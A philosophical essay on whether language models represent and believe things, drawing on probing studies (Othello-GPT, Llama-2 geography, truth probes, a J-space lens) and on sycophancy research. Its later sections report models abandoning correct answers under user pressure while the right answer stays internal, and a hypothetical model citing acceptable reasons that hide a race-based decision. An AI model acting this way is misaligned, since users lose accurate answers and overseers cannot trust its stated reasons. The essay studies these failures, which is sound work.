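Researchers can make swaps like this deliberately, because they can read and change every activation in a network whose weights they have. To interpret the results, they need to say when an activation counts as representing something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three tests, which draw on theories of content such as Shea's. Millière and Buckner use a similar set:

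1. The activation carries information about some feature.
2. The model uses this information to perform its task.
3. The activation can be wrong about the feature, and some of the model's mistakes happen because it is.

### Singular and plural verbs

Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children", and the feature is whether the subject is singular or plural. The subject, "man", is singular, so the model should write "is", not "are".

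For the first test, researchers train a probe on activations from sentences whose subjects they have labelled singular or plural, and then try it on new sentences. If the two labels are equally common, someone who knows nothing about a sentence has one bit of uncertainty about which label is correct. The probe's average loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. So if the loss is 0.2 bits, the activation carries at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

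*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of probing, warns that a successful probe can be hard to interpret. A powerful probe might compute the answer itself from whatever information the activations contain. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those just as well, its success on the real labels is better evidence of what the probe can learn than of what the model represents.

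Some theories of content make this first test very important. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something only requires carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But smoke would also pass this test, because it carries information about fire, so Harding adds the other tests.

For the second test, researchers erase the information about grammatical number until probes can no longer detect it. If a model that gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% now gives each 50%, it was probably using that information. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its prediction is also worse, but the erasure has affected tense, not number.

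A less obvious problem with an intervention is that erasing grammatical number from an activation may also scramble information about the sentence's structure. The model would then give "is" and "are" similar probabilities because it could no longer identify which noun was the subject. Harding recommends training probes for other features and checking that their results stay roughly the same after the intervention. Researchers can never check every feature, so she treats the evidence as a matter of degree.

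The third test starts from a mistake, such as the model writing a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether the probe classifies the activation as plural, then shift the activation towards singular and leave everything else unchanged. If the model now writes the singular verb, the activation probably misrepresented the subject as plural and caused the mistake. Harding's own example is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the model accepts the sentence after researchers change the activation to mark "waltzes" as a noun, it had presumably been treating the word as a verb.

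This doesn't remove the disjunction problem. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", the probe classifies the activation as singular, and shifting it to plural produces "are". The activation may represent the subject's number, in which case it was wrong, or it may represent the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet", in which case it was right and the mistake was in how the rest of the model used it. A theory of content has to settle which is correct. A function theorist could point out that training penalised "is" in sentences like this, so the subject's number was what mattered.

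Training doesn't always favour one answer, however. Millière and Buckner describe models that learned only from text in which subjects were next to their verbs. These models would have been rewarded equally for following the subject or the nearest noun, just as Fodor's frogs were for snapping at flies or at small, dark things. Yet the models produced the right verbs in new sentences where many words separated the subject from the verb. An experiment can therefore reveal which feature a model follows even when training rewarded the candidates equally. It is less clear that a function theorist can say the model was *supposed* to follow that feature.

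*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third test. Harding includes it because she wants representation to explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. The paper replies that neither explains anything on its own, so we can tell whether a state represents something without testing for misrepresentation. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes explanations less general. These may be good reasons to drop the test if we only want to know how a model works, but to know whether a state is *about* something, as a thought is and smoke isn't, we have to consider whether the state can be wrong.

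### Othello-GPT

Grammatical number is a feature of text, so a model could pass all three tests without representing anything other than text. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small network, Othello-GPT, represented the state of a game board, which its training data never showed directly.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, each naming a square, without the rules, a picture of the board or the colours of the discs.

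One set of games came from championships. A much larger set, of about 20 million, came from a program that chose legal moves at random. The network's top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves after training on the random games, and about once in 20 after training on the championship games. The network couldn't have reached the lower rate by memorising games. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a network trained on the rest still almost never made an illegal prediction in the removed games.

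They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong about a fifth of the time. Nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong less than 2% of the time. On a network with random weights, the nonlinear probes were wrong about a quarter of the time, so their accuracy on the trained network wasn't simply due to the probes computing the board themselves.

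To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. On average, the two sets differed by more than two moves without the intervention and by about a tenth of a move with it. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

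Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) later explained why the linear probes had done so badly. The network predicts the moves of both players, and it codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc that stays in place for two turns is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is, so a linear probe for "black" that fits the first turn will be wrong on the second. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, linear probes were almost always right, and the researchers could flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single list of numbers to the activations.

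This is a small example of Frege's puzzle. "The black disc on C4" and "my disc on C4" may refer to the same disc, and we can convert one description into the other if we know whose turn it is. The first probes found the information under a description that the network wasn't using. So a successful probe doesn't show how a state presents its object, even when it correctly identifies the object.

Othello-GPT clearly passes the first two tests. The interventions also partly satisfy the third, since flipping a disc in the network's internal board makes it predict moves that are illegal in the actual game, as it should if that board is now wrong. But the researchers caused that error themselves. To complete the third test, they would need to take an illegal move the network predicted without intervention, check whether the board decoded by the probe was already wrong, and see whether correcting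 the internal board produced a legal move.

We can also answer part of the earlier worry about games that a computer generated without representing a board. A program that picks legal moves at random has to track which squares are occupied and by which player. So the program's memory contained a board of a kind, which explains why the recorded moves were legal.

Millière and Buckner report later work which suggests that Othello-GPT has no single, consistent procedure for working out the board. It seems to combine many local rules, some of which conflict. One rule might be that if the last move was at A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied, a certain disc has probably been flipped. Together, these rules usually give the right answer. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a network they trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always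 suggested legal turns, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that don't exist, and it often failed when forced to take detours.

The local rules are compatible with the network's states being about squares. Someone who knows a town only by a few familiar routes may be unable to draw a consistent map of it, but her thoughts about the post office are still about the post office. The local rules do count against the stronger claim that the network has a coherent model of the game. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out possible moves in advance. It had no obvious reason to learn to, since training rewarded it for predicting the next move and not for winning.

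### Places and dates in Llama-2

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models trained on ordinary text represent where places are and when people lived or events happened. They mainly used Meta's existing Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines, and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a date such as the year a person died, from these activations. They trained only the probes, although some later accounts say they trained the language models for the study.

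In the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in the positions of places around the world, but less than half for places within New York City. They accounted for about 84% of the variation in the dates of historical figures. The model learned from text, but the probe learned from real coordinates, so some of the geographical information may have come from the probe. For example, if an activation carried only the information that a town is in France, a probe could learn where France is and place the town there. The researchers checked this by leaving all the places in one country out of the probe's training. Its estimates for that country became much worse, so some of its accuracy did come from learning where countries are.

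The study therefore passes the first test, with that reservation, but the evidence for the second is more limited. Gurnee and Tegmark found single units in the network that responded to dates or locations, and when they fixed the value of one date unit, the decade the model predicted for a work changed. This shows that the unit affects some predictions about dates, but not that the model uses the whole arrangement of places found by the probes when it answers a question about geography.

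### A map of the world or a map of the text

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks what else such an arrangement would need to represent the world. Like Shea, he holds that a structural correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids.

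First, the relations among the internal states must affect what the system does. Neurons might differ in colour, and their shades might happen to match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. In language models, the relevant relations are often distances and directions between lists of numbers. Jack Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that these affect the model's output. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular list of numbers to the activation, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list when the model was about to write "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be all that the model does, but the result suggests that the model uses the relation between a country and its capital in a general way.

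Secondly, the system's success must depend on how well its internal relations match the relations outside. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in several language models with a standard map of colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match, so that words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. But people also use words for similar colours in similar sentences. Williams raises the rival explanation that the models may succeed because their activations match these patterns of use, and that they match the colours only because the patterns of use do. The same could be true of places, if people tend to mention nearby towns together.

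To decide between the two explanations, we have to say what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but that few people have heard about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks that this depends on whether the model has had preference training or only next-token training. (The judges in this case would presumably prefer "Warsaw" too, which is the earlier problem about shared mistakes.)

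A model trained only to predict text may still represent things other than text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the correct capitals and adjust its answer away from them. Williams therefore proposes an experiment. People probably write "Australia" with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja", so the map of real capitals differs from the map of common word pairs. Researchers could shift a model's activations to fit one map more closely, then the other, and see which change improves its performance more. They should measure performance by how probable the answers are if the model has had only next-token training, and by how accurate they are if it has had preference training.

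The closest study to this that Williams discusses is from 2023, by Yida Chen and colleagues, who worked with two smaller models. They trained probes for latitude and longitude, then moved the activations for a city closer to the correct coordinates or further away. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, which is good evidence that the models use this information. Moving them closer helped slightly, which suggests that some of the models' mistakes came from representing cities in slightly the wrong place. This is weak evidence that the models also meet Harding's third test.

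Williams thinks the researchers in this study should have measured whether the models' answers were probable, not whether they were true, because the models had learned only to predict tokens. He also points out that the researchers tested only the match with real geography. Without a similar test of the match with word patterns, we can't tell which match explains the models' success.

This seems right, but the two explanations may not always compete. If people mention Lyon and Grenoble together because the cities are close, a model could track where the cities are by tracking how people write about them, much as the magnetic bacteria find oxygen-poor water by lining up with a magnetic field. Williams's experiment can separate the two maps only where they differ. We need a theory of content to choose between them where they agree, and Neander and Millikan would probably choose differently.

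In 2025 interpretability researchers found that a language model tracks its position in a document, partly using activations that resemble the "place cells" and "boundary cells" in the brains of mice. This position is a fact about the text, so the question of whether the activations represent the text or the outside world hardly arises. The result may pass every test of exploitation, but it isn't evidence about whether the model can represent cities.

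### Probes for truth

Researchers have also looked for an internal state that tracks whether a sentence is true, by training probes on true and false statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain". The probes often did well on similar statements. But when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) tested them on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of Spain", they did worse than chance. Millière and Buckner conclude that the probes had learned some superficial feature that usually goes with truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

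The probes did worse than chance, which is striking because a probe that had found nothing useful should have been right about half the time. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation based on their finding that activations separate true from false statements along two directions. One direction separates them in the same way whether or not the statement contains a negation, and the other reverses for negated statements.

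We can see the effect with a little algebra. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation has the value *at* along the first direction and *bts* along the second, where *a* and *b* are positive. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements can't tell the directions apart, because *s* is always 1. If it simply adds them, its score is

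(*a* + *b*)*t* for affirmative statements, and (*a* − *b*)*t* for negated ones.

If *b* is larger than *a*, the second score has the wrong sign. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a true affirmative statement scores 3, but a true negated statement scores −1, so the probe classifies it as false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn to use only the first direction. Bürger and colleagues trained probes this way, and these probes worked much better on negated statements.

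The second direction may track more than a superficial feature. The product *ts* is 1 both when "Paris is the capital of France" is true and when "Paris is not the capital of France" is false, so it depends only on whether Paris is the capital of France. A probe that follows this direction misclassifies negated sentences but might correctly indicate whether Paris is the capital. The result is also consistent with the direction tracking only how strongly a text associates "Paris" with "capital of France", whatever else the sentence contains.

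There is some evidence that models use directions of this kind. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) shifted activations along a direction that separated true statements from false ones, which made a model classify false statements as true and true statements as false. So the better truth directions pass the second test as well as the first, at least for simple statements. But the training statements in such studies are mostly facts that people agree on, so a probe trained on them could be tracking what is widely believed rather than what is true. Distinguishing the two requires statements that most people get wrong, such as the claim that bats are blind.

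The third test is particularly hard to apply here. If a model writes that bats are blind and the truth probe classifies the sentence as true, the model's state was probably wrong. If the probe classifies it as false, the mistake occurred later, perhaps because the model was continuing a text by someone who believed it. Whether either state counts as a belief depends on further standards, such as consistency across subjects.

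### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

The probes described so far test for features that researchers have chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method that doesn't require labelled examples. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method starts from a small change to an activation at one of the model's middle layers. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, both for the current token and for later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian describes how much each part of the final result changes in response. The researchers averaged this matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts:

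*J* = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in middle activation).

The Jacobian lens starts with the effect of middle-layer activations on the model's final activations, averaged over many contexts. It combines this with the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into a score for every token, which gives each token its own direction in the middle layer. An activation that points strongly in the "lightning" direction tends, across many contexts, to make the model more likely to write "lightning" now or later. The averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to write, even if it isn't about to write it. "J-space" refers to what can be built from a few of these directions at a time, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

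In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again, but swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations and left the rest unchanged. The model answered "Rugby".

They repeated this with other categories, such as animals and countries, choosing replacement words that the model had been unlikely to say. The exchange put the replacement among the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials. To see whether the J-space mattered more than other parts of the activation, they recorded the model's typical activation for each concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Exchanging the inside part succeeded in 59% of trials, although it made up only 6–7% of the variation. Exchanging the outside part at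 the same strength succeeded in 5%, and this effect disappeared when they prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they began its reply with a statement that it had detected one. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model was processing the user's message, it reported that the thought was about lightning. It identified most of the concepts they tried. The model didn't write "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the change hadn't simply made it say the word at every opportunity.

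The same set-up shows why we shouldn't take such reports at face value. With nothing implanted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". That word also appeared in the lens while the model was processing the prompt, so the report may have reflected something in the model's activations. But no one had implanted a thought about elephants, and the researchers themselves had written the claim that the model detected one.

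The lens can also show steps that never appear in the output. The researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Through successive layers, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next part of the copied sentence. When they told the model to ignore a topic, the topic appeared in the lens less often than when they told the model to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

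Other results suggest that a model can use information without being ready to put it into words. Given a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. Anthropic reports in a post accompanying the paper that Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked its J-space, but lost its more complex abilities.

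The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think makes information in the brain available for speech and reasoning. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two who developed this theory, Dehaene and Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the paper kept changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model with public weights, and concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, which is a separate question from whether its states are about anything.

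These experiments pass the second test more convincingly than most, because the researchers changed particular concepts, predicted what the model would say, and compared the effect with that of other changes of the same size. But the method identifies each direction by a word that the model tends to produce, which raises the same question we asked about the state H and the word "horse". The "Soccer" direction may represent the word "soccer" and not the game.

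In Anthropic's example, once "France" has appeared in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. Having this many uses makes it less likely that the state is only a preparation to write "France". Still, the uses could all depend on what people write about France, so Williams's rival explanation applies here too.

The first test is less straightforward, because a lens that shows what a model may say doesn't show whether this matches anything in the world. In the arithmetic example it does match, because 3² is nine. The lens also sometimes shows that a model has identified a bug in a program or a protein's function from its sequence, and researchers can check whether the model is correct.

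The choice of a sport can't pass the third test, because the model wasn't supposed to think of any particular sport, so "Soccer" was neither right nor wrong. The protein would be a better case. Researchers could collect proteins whose function the model gets wrong, check whether the wrong function already appeared in the lens before the model answered, and replace it with the right one. If the model then answered correctly, and also changed what it said about where the protein is found or what happens when it is missing, its earlier state would have been wrong in a way that explained several mistakes.

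## Whether a language model can be answerable for what it says

Suppose researchers find and correct the internal state that made a model get a protein's function wrong. A follower of Kant and Sellars will say this doesn't show that the model made a *judgement*. On this view, a biologist is answerable for a claim when her colleagues ask her for reasons, and no list of causes inside a system amounts to being answerable in that way.

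If causes don't settle what a state is about, then neither a probe of a language model nor a scan of a person's brain can establish that the model or the person judges anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) compares a probe to a scan of someone considering a claim, from which a researcher tries to infer whether she believes it. In McDowell's terms, the scan could reveal what enables her to judge but not what judging consists in. So the premise that content doesn't reduce to causes gives us no reason to deny that models judge while accepting that people do, and no reason to think that models judge.

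A Kantian could reply that we don't need a scan to know that people judge, because they give us reasons when we talk to them. But models also give reasons when asked, so she has to say what their conversation lacks. She might point to their training. Models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of arguments and apologies, so they would probably produce these whether or not they judged anything. This makes a model's conversation weaker evidence of judgment than a person's, but it doesn't show that the model judges nothing, since we would expect much the same conversation from a model that did judge.

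Causal facts about a language model could still show that it can't make judgments, if judging requires something it lacks, such as a lasting memory. A Kantian can accept this, since she agrees that thinking depends on physical conditions. But she then has to say what the requirement is and why judging needs it.

### Meaning that belongs to someone else

Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, credits models with a "dynamic" form of derived intentionality because, unlike a map, a model produces new sentences that suit the conversation. Tortoreto proposes that this falls short of original intentionality because the model is not a subject whom others can hold answerable for its commitments. An engineer who says that a bridge is safe has committed herself to something, but Tortoreto thinks a model that prints the same sentence is operating through a meaning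 it doesn't own. Preference training adjusts the model to other people's norms.

Tortoreto uses a comparison with people's implicit beliefs to identify what makes the difference, and denies that it is consciousness, introspection or biology. Suppose a manager rates men's job applications higher than women's without noticing. Like a model's states, her bias is spread over many small connections, comes from statistical patterns in what she has seen, and is hard to inspect. But a colleague who notices the bias can ask her to justify it or change it.

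The comparison supports Tortoreto's claim that this kind of vehicle doesn't itself prevent a model from having original intentionality. But it also suggests that a state can have content before anyone asks for reasons, since the manager's bias presumably concerned men's applications all along. Tortoreto can say that the bias has its content because it belongs to a subject who is answerable in general, but this leaves open what makes someone such a subject.

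Tortoreto calls the gap "architectural, not metaphysical", so a system with a quite different architecture could occupy the space of reasons. That view avoids the mistake of excluding machines merely because causes explain what they do. But standing can also be social. A judge's verdict binds people because of her office, and an impostor with an identical brain could not give one. If answerability were like this, people could grant it to a model without changing its architecture. If it isn't, we need to know what abilities a system must have to be answerable.

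Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that making a model conscious would not be enough to give it semantic intentionality, which belongs to states that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. He distinguishes this from procedural intentionality, which is the directedness of actions towards goals. He imagines a person copying Egyptian hieroglyphs. She is conscious and intends to draw the signs, but they mean nothing to her, although an Egyptologist could read them. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and goals together don't guarantee semantic intentionality. He thinks current models lack the commitment to truth that it requires.

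The example shows that a conscious person can produce signs without understanding *those signs*. It doesn't show that a conscious being could lack semantic intentionality altogether, because the copier has many thoughts that can be wrong. She might believe she has drawn an owl facing left when it faces right. Unlike a language model, she also couldn't reply to a letter written in hieroglyphs.

Krzanowski considers the objection that models inherit meaning from the text they learn from. He answers that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. But a child who grew up among people who talked only nonsense would presumably learn to talk nonsense too, and we don't conclude from this that ordinary children mean nothing. Krzanowski allows that sufficiently complex organisation might give rise to norms, but says nobody has explained how.

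### Starting from what people say about chatbots

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from ordinary observations rather than a theory of content. One such observation is that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when someone asks it what the capital of France is. They then use assumptions about how mental capacities are connected to argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

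They criticise people who say that a model is "just" autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but that doesn't make it *just* linen and cotton, with no value. They also deny that strange mistakes show that a model has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts. This suggests that a thinker can fail to give reasons on a particular occasion and still be a thinker.

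A critic will say that whether ChatGPT really *answers* is the very point in dispute. People say that a cash machine "thinks" a card has expired without meaning it literally. Cappelen and Dever argue that remarks about ChatGPT's understanding are not loose talk or pretence, but people can mean something literally and still be wrong. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that developers deliberately build chatbots that seem human, which leads users to attribute mental states to them sincerely. It cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. If design can produce that belief whether or not it is true, it can presumably also produce the belief that a chatbot understands.

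People ordinarily treat a chatbot as something that can be wrong, but hold the company that provides it responsible for what it says. If a chatbot tells someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, she may ask it to check the dose, but she will complain to the company.

### From representation to belief

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models meet five conditions that existing theories place on representation. A system's internal states must carry information, affect what it does, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models meet all five, at least to some degree.

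Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that models have beliefs and desires, because most theories also connect these to stable dispositions to act. A small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe.

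Neither suggestion makes models very answerable. If each conversation produces a new agent, nobody can start a new conversation and ask the earlier agent to defend what it said. If a model says whatever pleases people, its sentences don't reliably express any beliefs it may have. Models that write software seem more like agents, since they plan, test their work and revise it over many steps. But users set their goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that current agents start each session without memory of earlier ones. They consider the question open.

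Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that someone who has a belief ought to change it in response to strong contrary evidence, and that a person ought to do something only if she can. It follows that a system has beliefs only if it can revise them, which seems to rule out beliefs in a model whose weights no longer change. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can adapt to what it reads during a conversation, even if it keeps nothing afterwards, and that people forget things too.

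Herrmann and Levinstein ask how researchers could find out what a model believes. With people, they can use money. Suppose a woman's real confidence that it will rain is *p*, and she announces *x*. She receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Her expected payment is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *x* equals *p*. If she is 80% confident and says so, she can expect 84 cents, but if she claims to be certain she can expect only 80. Models can't receive the money, and it is unclear that they would want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four standards for counting it as a belief:

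- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together, so it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** it marks truth in the same way across subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

A state can meet each of the four standards to a greater or lesser degree. The paper leaves open whether any model has a state that meets all four well enough. The probes that failed on sentences containing "not" did badly on coherence, even though they were accurate on simple sentences.

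These standards concern whether a state tracks truth and guides what a model does. They don't settle whether the model is answerable, but they help with one problem about giving reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. It might cite a candidate's experience, which sounds like an acceptable reason, when its recommendation actually depended on her race. Asking the model for more reasons might not reveal this, but evidence about which states it used could.

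### Accepting a correction or giving in

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes a user who corrects a model for saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model agrees that the capital is Canberra and apologises. But if the model would also have agreed and apologised had it said "Canberra" and the user wrongly insisted on "Sydney", its apology doesn't show that it recognised a mistake.

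If a model accepts a correction rather than merely giving in, we would expect several things:

- It changes its answer when the user cites an atlas, but not when he only sounds annoyed.
- It also changes related claims, such as what it said about where Australia's parliament meets.
- It keeps the new answer if the user later expresses doubt without giving a reason.
- The internal state that marked "Sydney is the capital" as true changes along with the words.

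Users are sometimes right, so even a user's unsupported assertion is some evidence, and a model that is unsure may have good reason to accept it. The model is at fault if it defers just as readily when it has strong evidence for its own answer.

Counting how often a model changes its answers doesn't distinguish correcting mistakes from abandoning right answers. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each changes 20 answers when a user asks "Are you sure?" One corrects its 20 mistakes and ends with 100 right answers, while the other replaces 20 right answers with wrong ones and ends with 60.

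Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models by replaying conversations with and without the user's challenge. To isolate the effect of the challenge, they subtracted the rate at which each model changed its answer without one. One set of questions asked for verdicts on 240 short moral stories. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without stating an opinion, the increase was only about 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points respectively. A model's resistance to one form of pressure is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another.

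The models changed their verdicts much more often on stories where their answers had already varied, as we would expect if they deferred when unsure. But some also gave up verdicts they had reached every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 17 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion.

Huang and Zhang also tested whether a model was more likely to hold its position if it had given reasons for it. In some replays, the model's earlier answer contained only a verdict, and in others it also included a rationale the model had written. The rationale reduced the effect of a confident opposing opinion by only 3 points on average. An equally long assertion of careful thought, with no argument, produced much of the same reduction. This is evidence against the idea that the models held their verdicts *because of* the reasons they had given, although the argument itself made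 some difference for Claude Haiku 4.5.

When challenged on arithmetic, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The first model comes closer to accepting a correction, because something relevant to the sum led to its new answer. But a derivation that the researchers inserted could make a model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

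*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that whether a model corrects itself or gives in when challenged depends on how much it may write before it answers. Even an uninformative challenge can help a model that has room to reason. By contrast, *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that uninformative challenges make models drop correct answers without fixing wrong ones. That study concerns short factual answers, which may explain the difference. A model can redo a sum, but it may have no way to work out the correct date of a battle.

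Repeated pressure also makes models more likely to abandon correct answers. *SPINE* (2026) counts a model as giving in only if it first stated the correct position, and finds that every model tested gave in more often as the turns of pressure accumulated. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that a model still answers correctly when researchers swap the options, and finds that several rounds of pressure change more answers than a single round does. Repeating an objection doesn't make it a better reason, so a model that gives in only because of repetition isn't accepting a correction, though people do this too. *SPINE* also finds that the models that resisted pressure best were more likely to return to the correct position after partly giving in.

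*Room to Reconsider* cites studies reporting that the correct answer is often still present in a model's intermediate layers after the model gives in to a user. The model then resembles an employee who agrees with her boss while still thinking he is wrong, which fits the suggestion that models say what pleases users. But this internal state may not be a belief. By the standard of use, it matters whether the state still guides anything else the model does, such as the advice it gives later in the conversation.

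It may also be hard to train a model to resist pressure without making it stubborn. *Room to Reconsider* reports earlier work in which changing activations to reduce sycophancy also made a model less likely to agree with users who were right. If that result holds, accepting a correction and giving in to pressure depend partly on the same internal features, at least in the models studied.

### What owning a claim would require

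Suppose a model changed its answers only for good reasons and revised its other claims to match. Leighton would call it "norm-sensitive", because it adjusts to the norms of conversation, but not "norm-responsible", which requires a speaker to recognise claims as its own commitments and be accountable for them.

Leighton draws on Robert Brandom and Huw Price, who explain meaning by the part sentences play in inference and social practice. On this approach, a model's sentence "whales are mammals" already contributes to reasoning. A reader can infer from it that whales are warm-blooded, and she can challenge it if she has contrary evidence. But the developers, the companies that deploy the model and its users are responsible for the sentence.

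Leighton's main evidence is that corrections don't last. In a new conversation, the model may say "Sydney" again. A model may also reason to opposite conclusions in two conversations without any pressure to reconcile them. Access to its old conversations doesn't solve this, because the model can retrieve an earlier statement without treating it as something it has to defend or withdraw.

This is a real difference between current models and most people, but I doubt Leighton's claim that it is a difference in kind. A woman with severe amnesia may repeat a mistake the day after someone corrects it. Yet during one conversation she can make a claim, listen to an objection and withdraw the claim because the objection is good. She is still answerable, though over a shorter period than other people.

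Leighton could reply that the woman knows, while she is talking, that the claim is hers. Being answerable would then depend on self-awareness rather than memory. But the two-year-old who gives up "doggie" when her father corrects her probably doesn't think of herself as having made a commitment. If we require such awareness, she isn't answerable either, and on the Kantian view she hasn't made a judgement. If we require less of her because she is still learning, we need to explain why a model can't meet the lower requirement too.

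Leighton says that better training won't remove the gap, but also that the argument concerns only current systems. Tortoreto's position is clearer, because it treats the gap as a fact about how these systems work, which could change. One could look for such a change in a model that keeps a memory. Suppose it tells a user on Monday that Australia's parliament is in Sydney, and she books a hotel there. On Friday, while helping her with something else, it finds a map showing the parliament in Canberra. If the model treated Monday's claim as its own, it would tell her it had made a mistake and she should change her booking, whereas a model that only responds to challenges would do nothing, because nobody has challenged it.

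A Kantian could still say that this model only behaves as if it were answerable. But she can't support this by pointing to the causes of its behaviour, since she holds that causes don't settle whether people are answerable. She would have to name something that the woman with amnesia has and the model lacks, and consciousness is the obvious candidate. Tortoreto and Krzanowski can't simply appeal to it, because Tortoreto denies that consciousness makes the difference and Krzanowski thinks it would not be enough.
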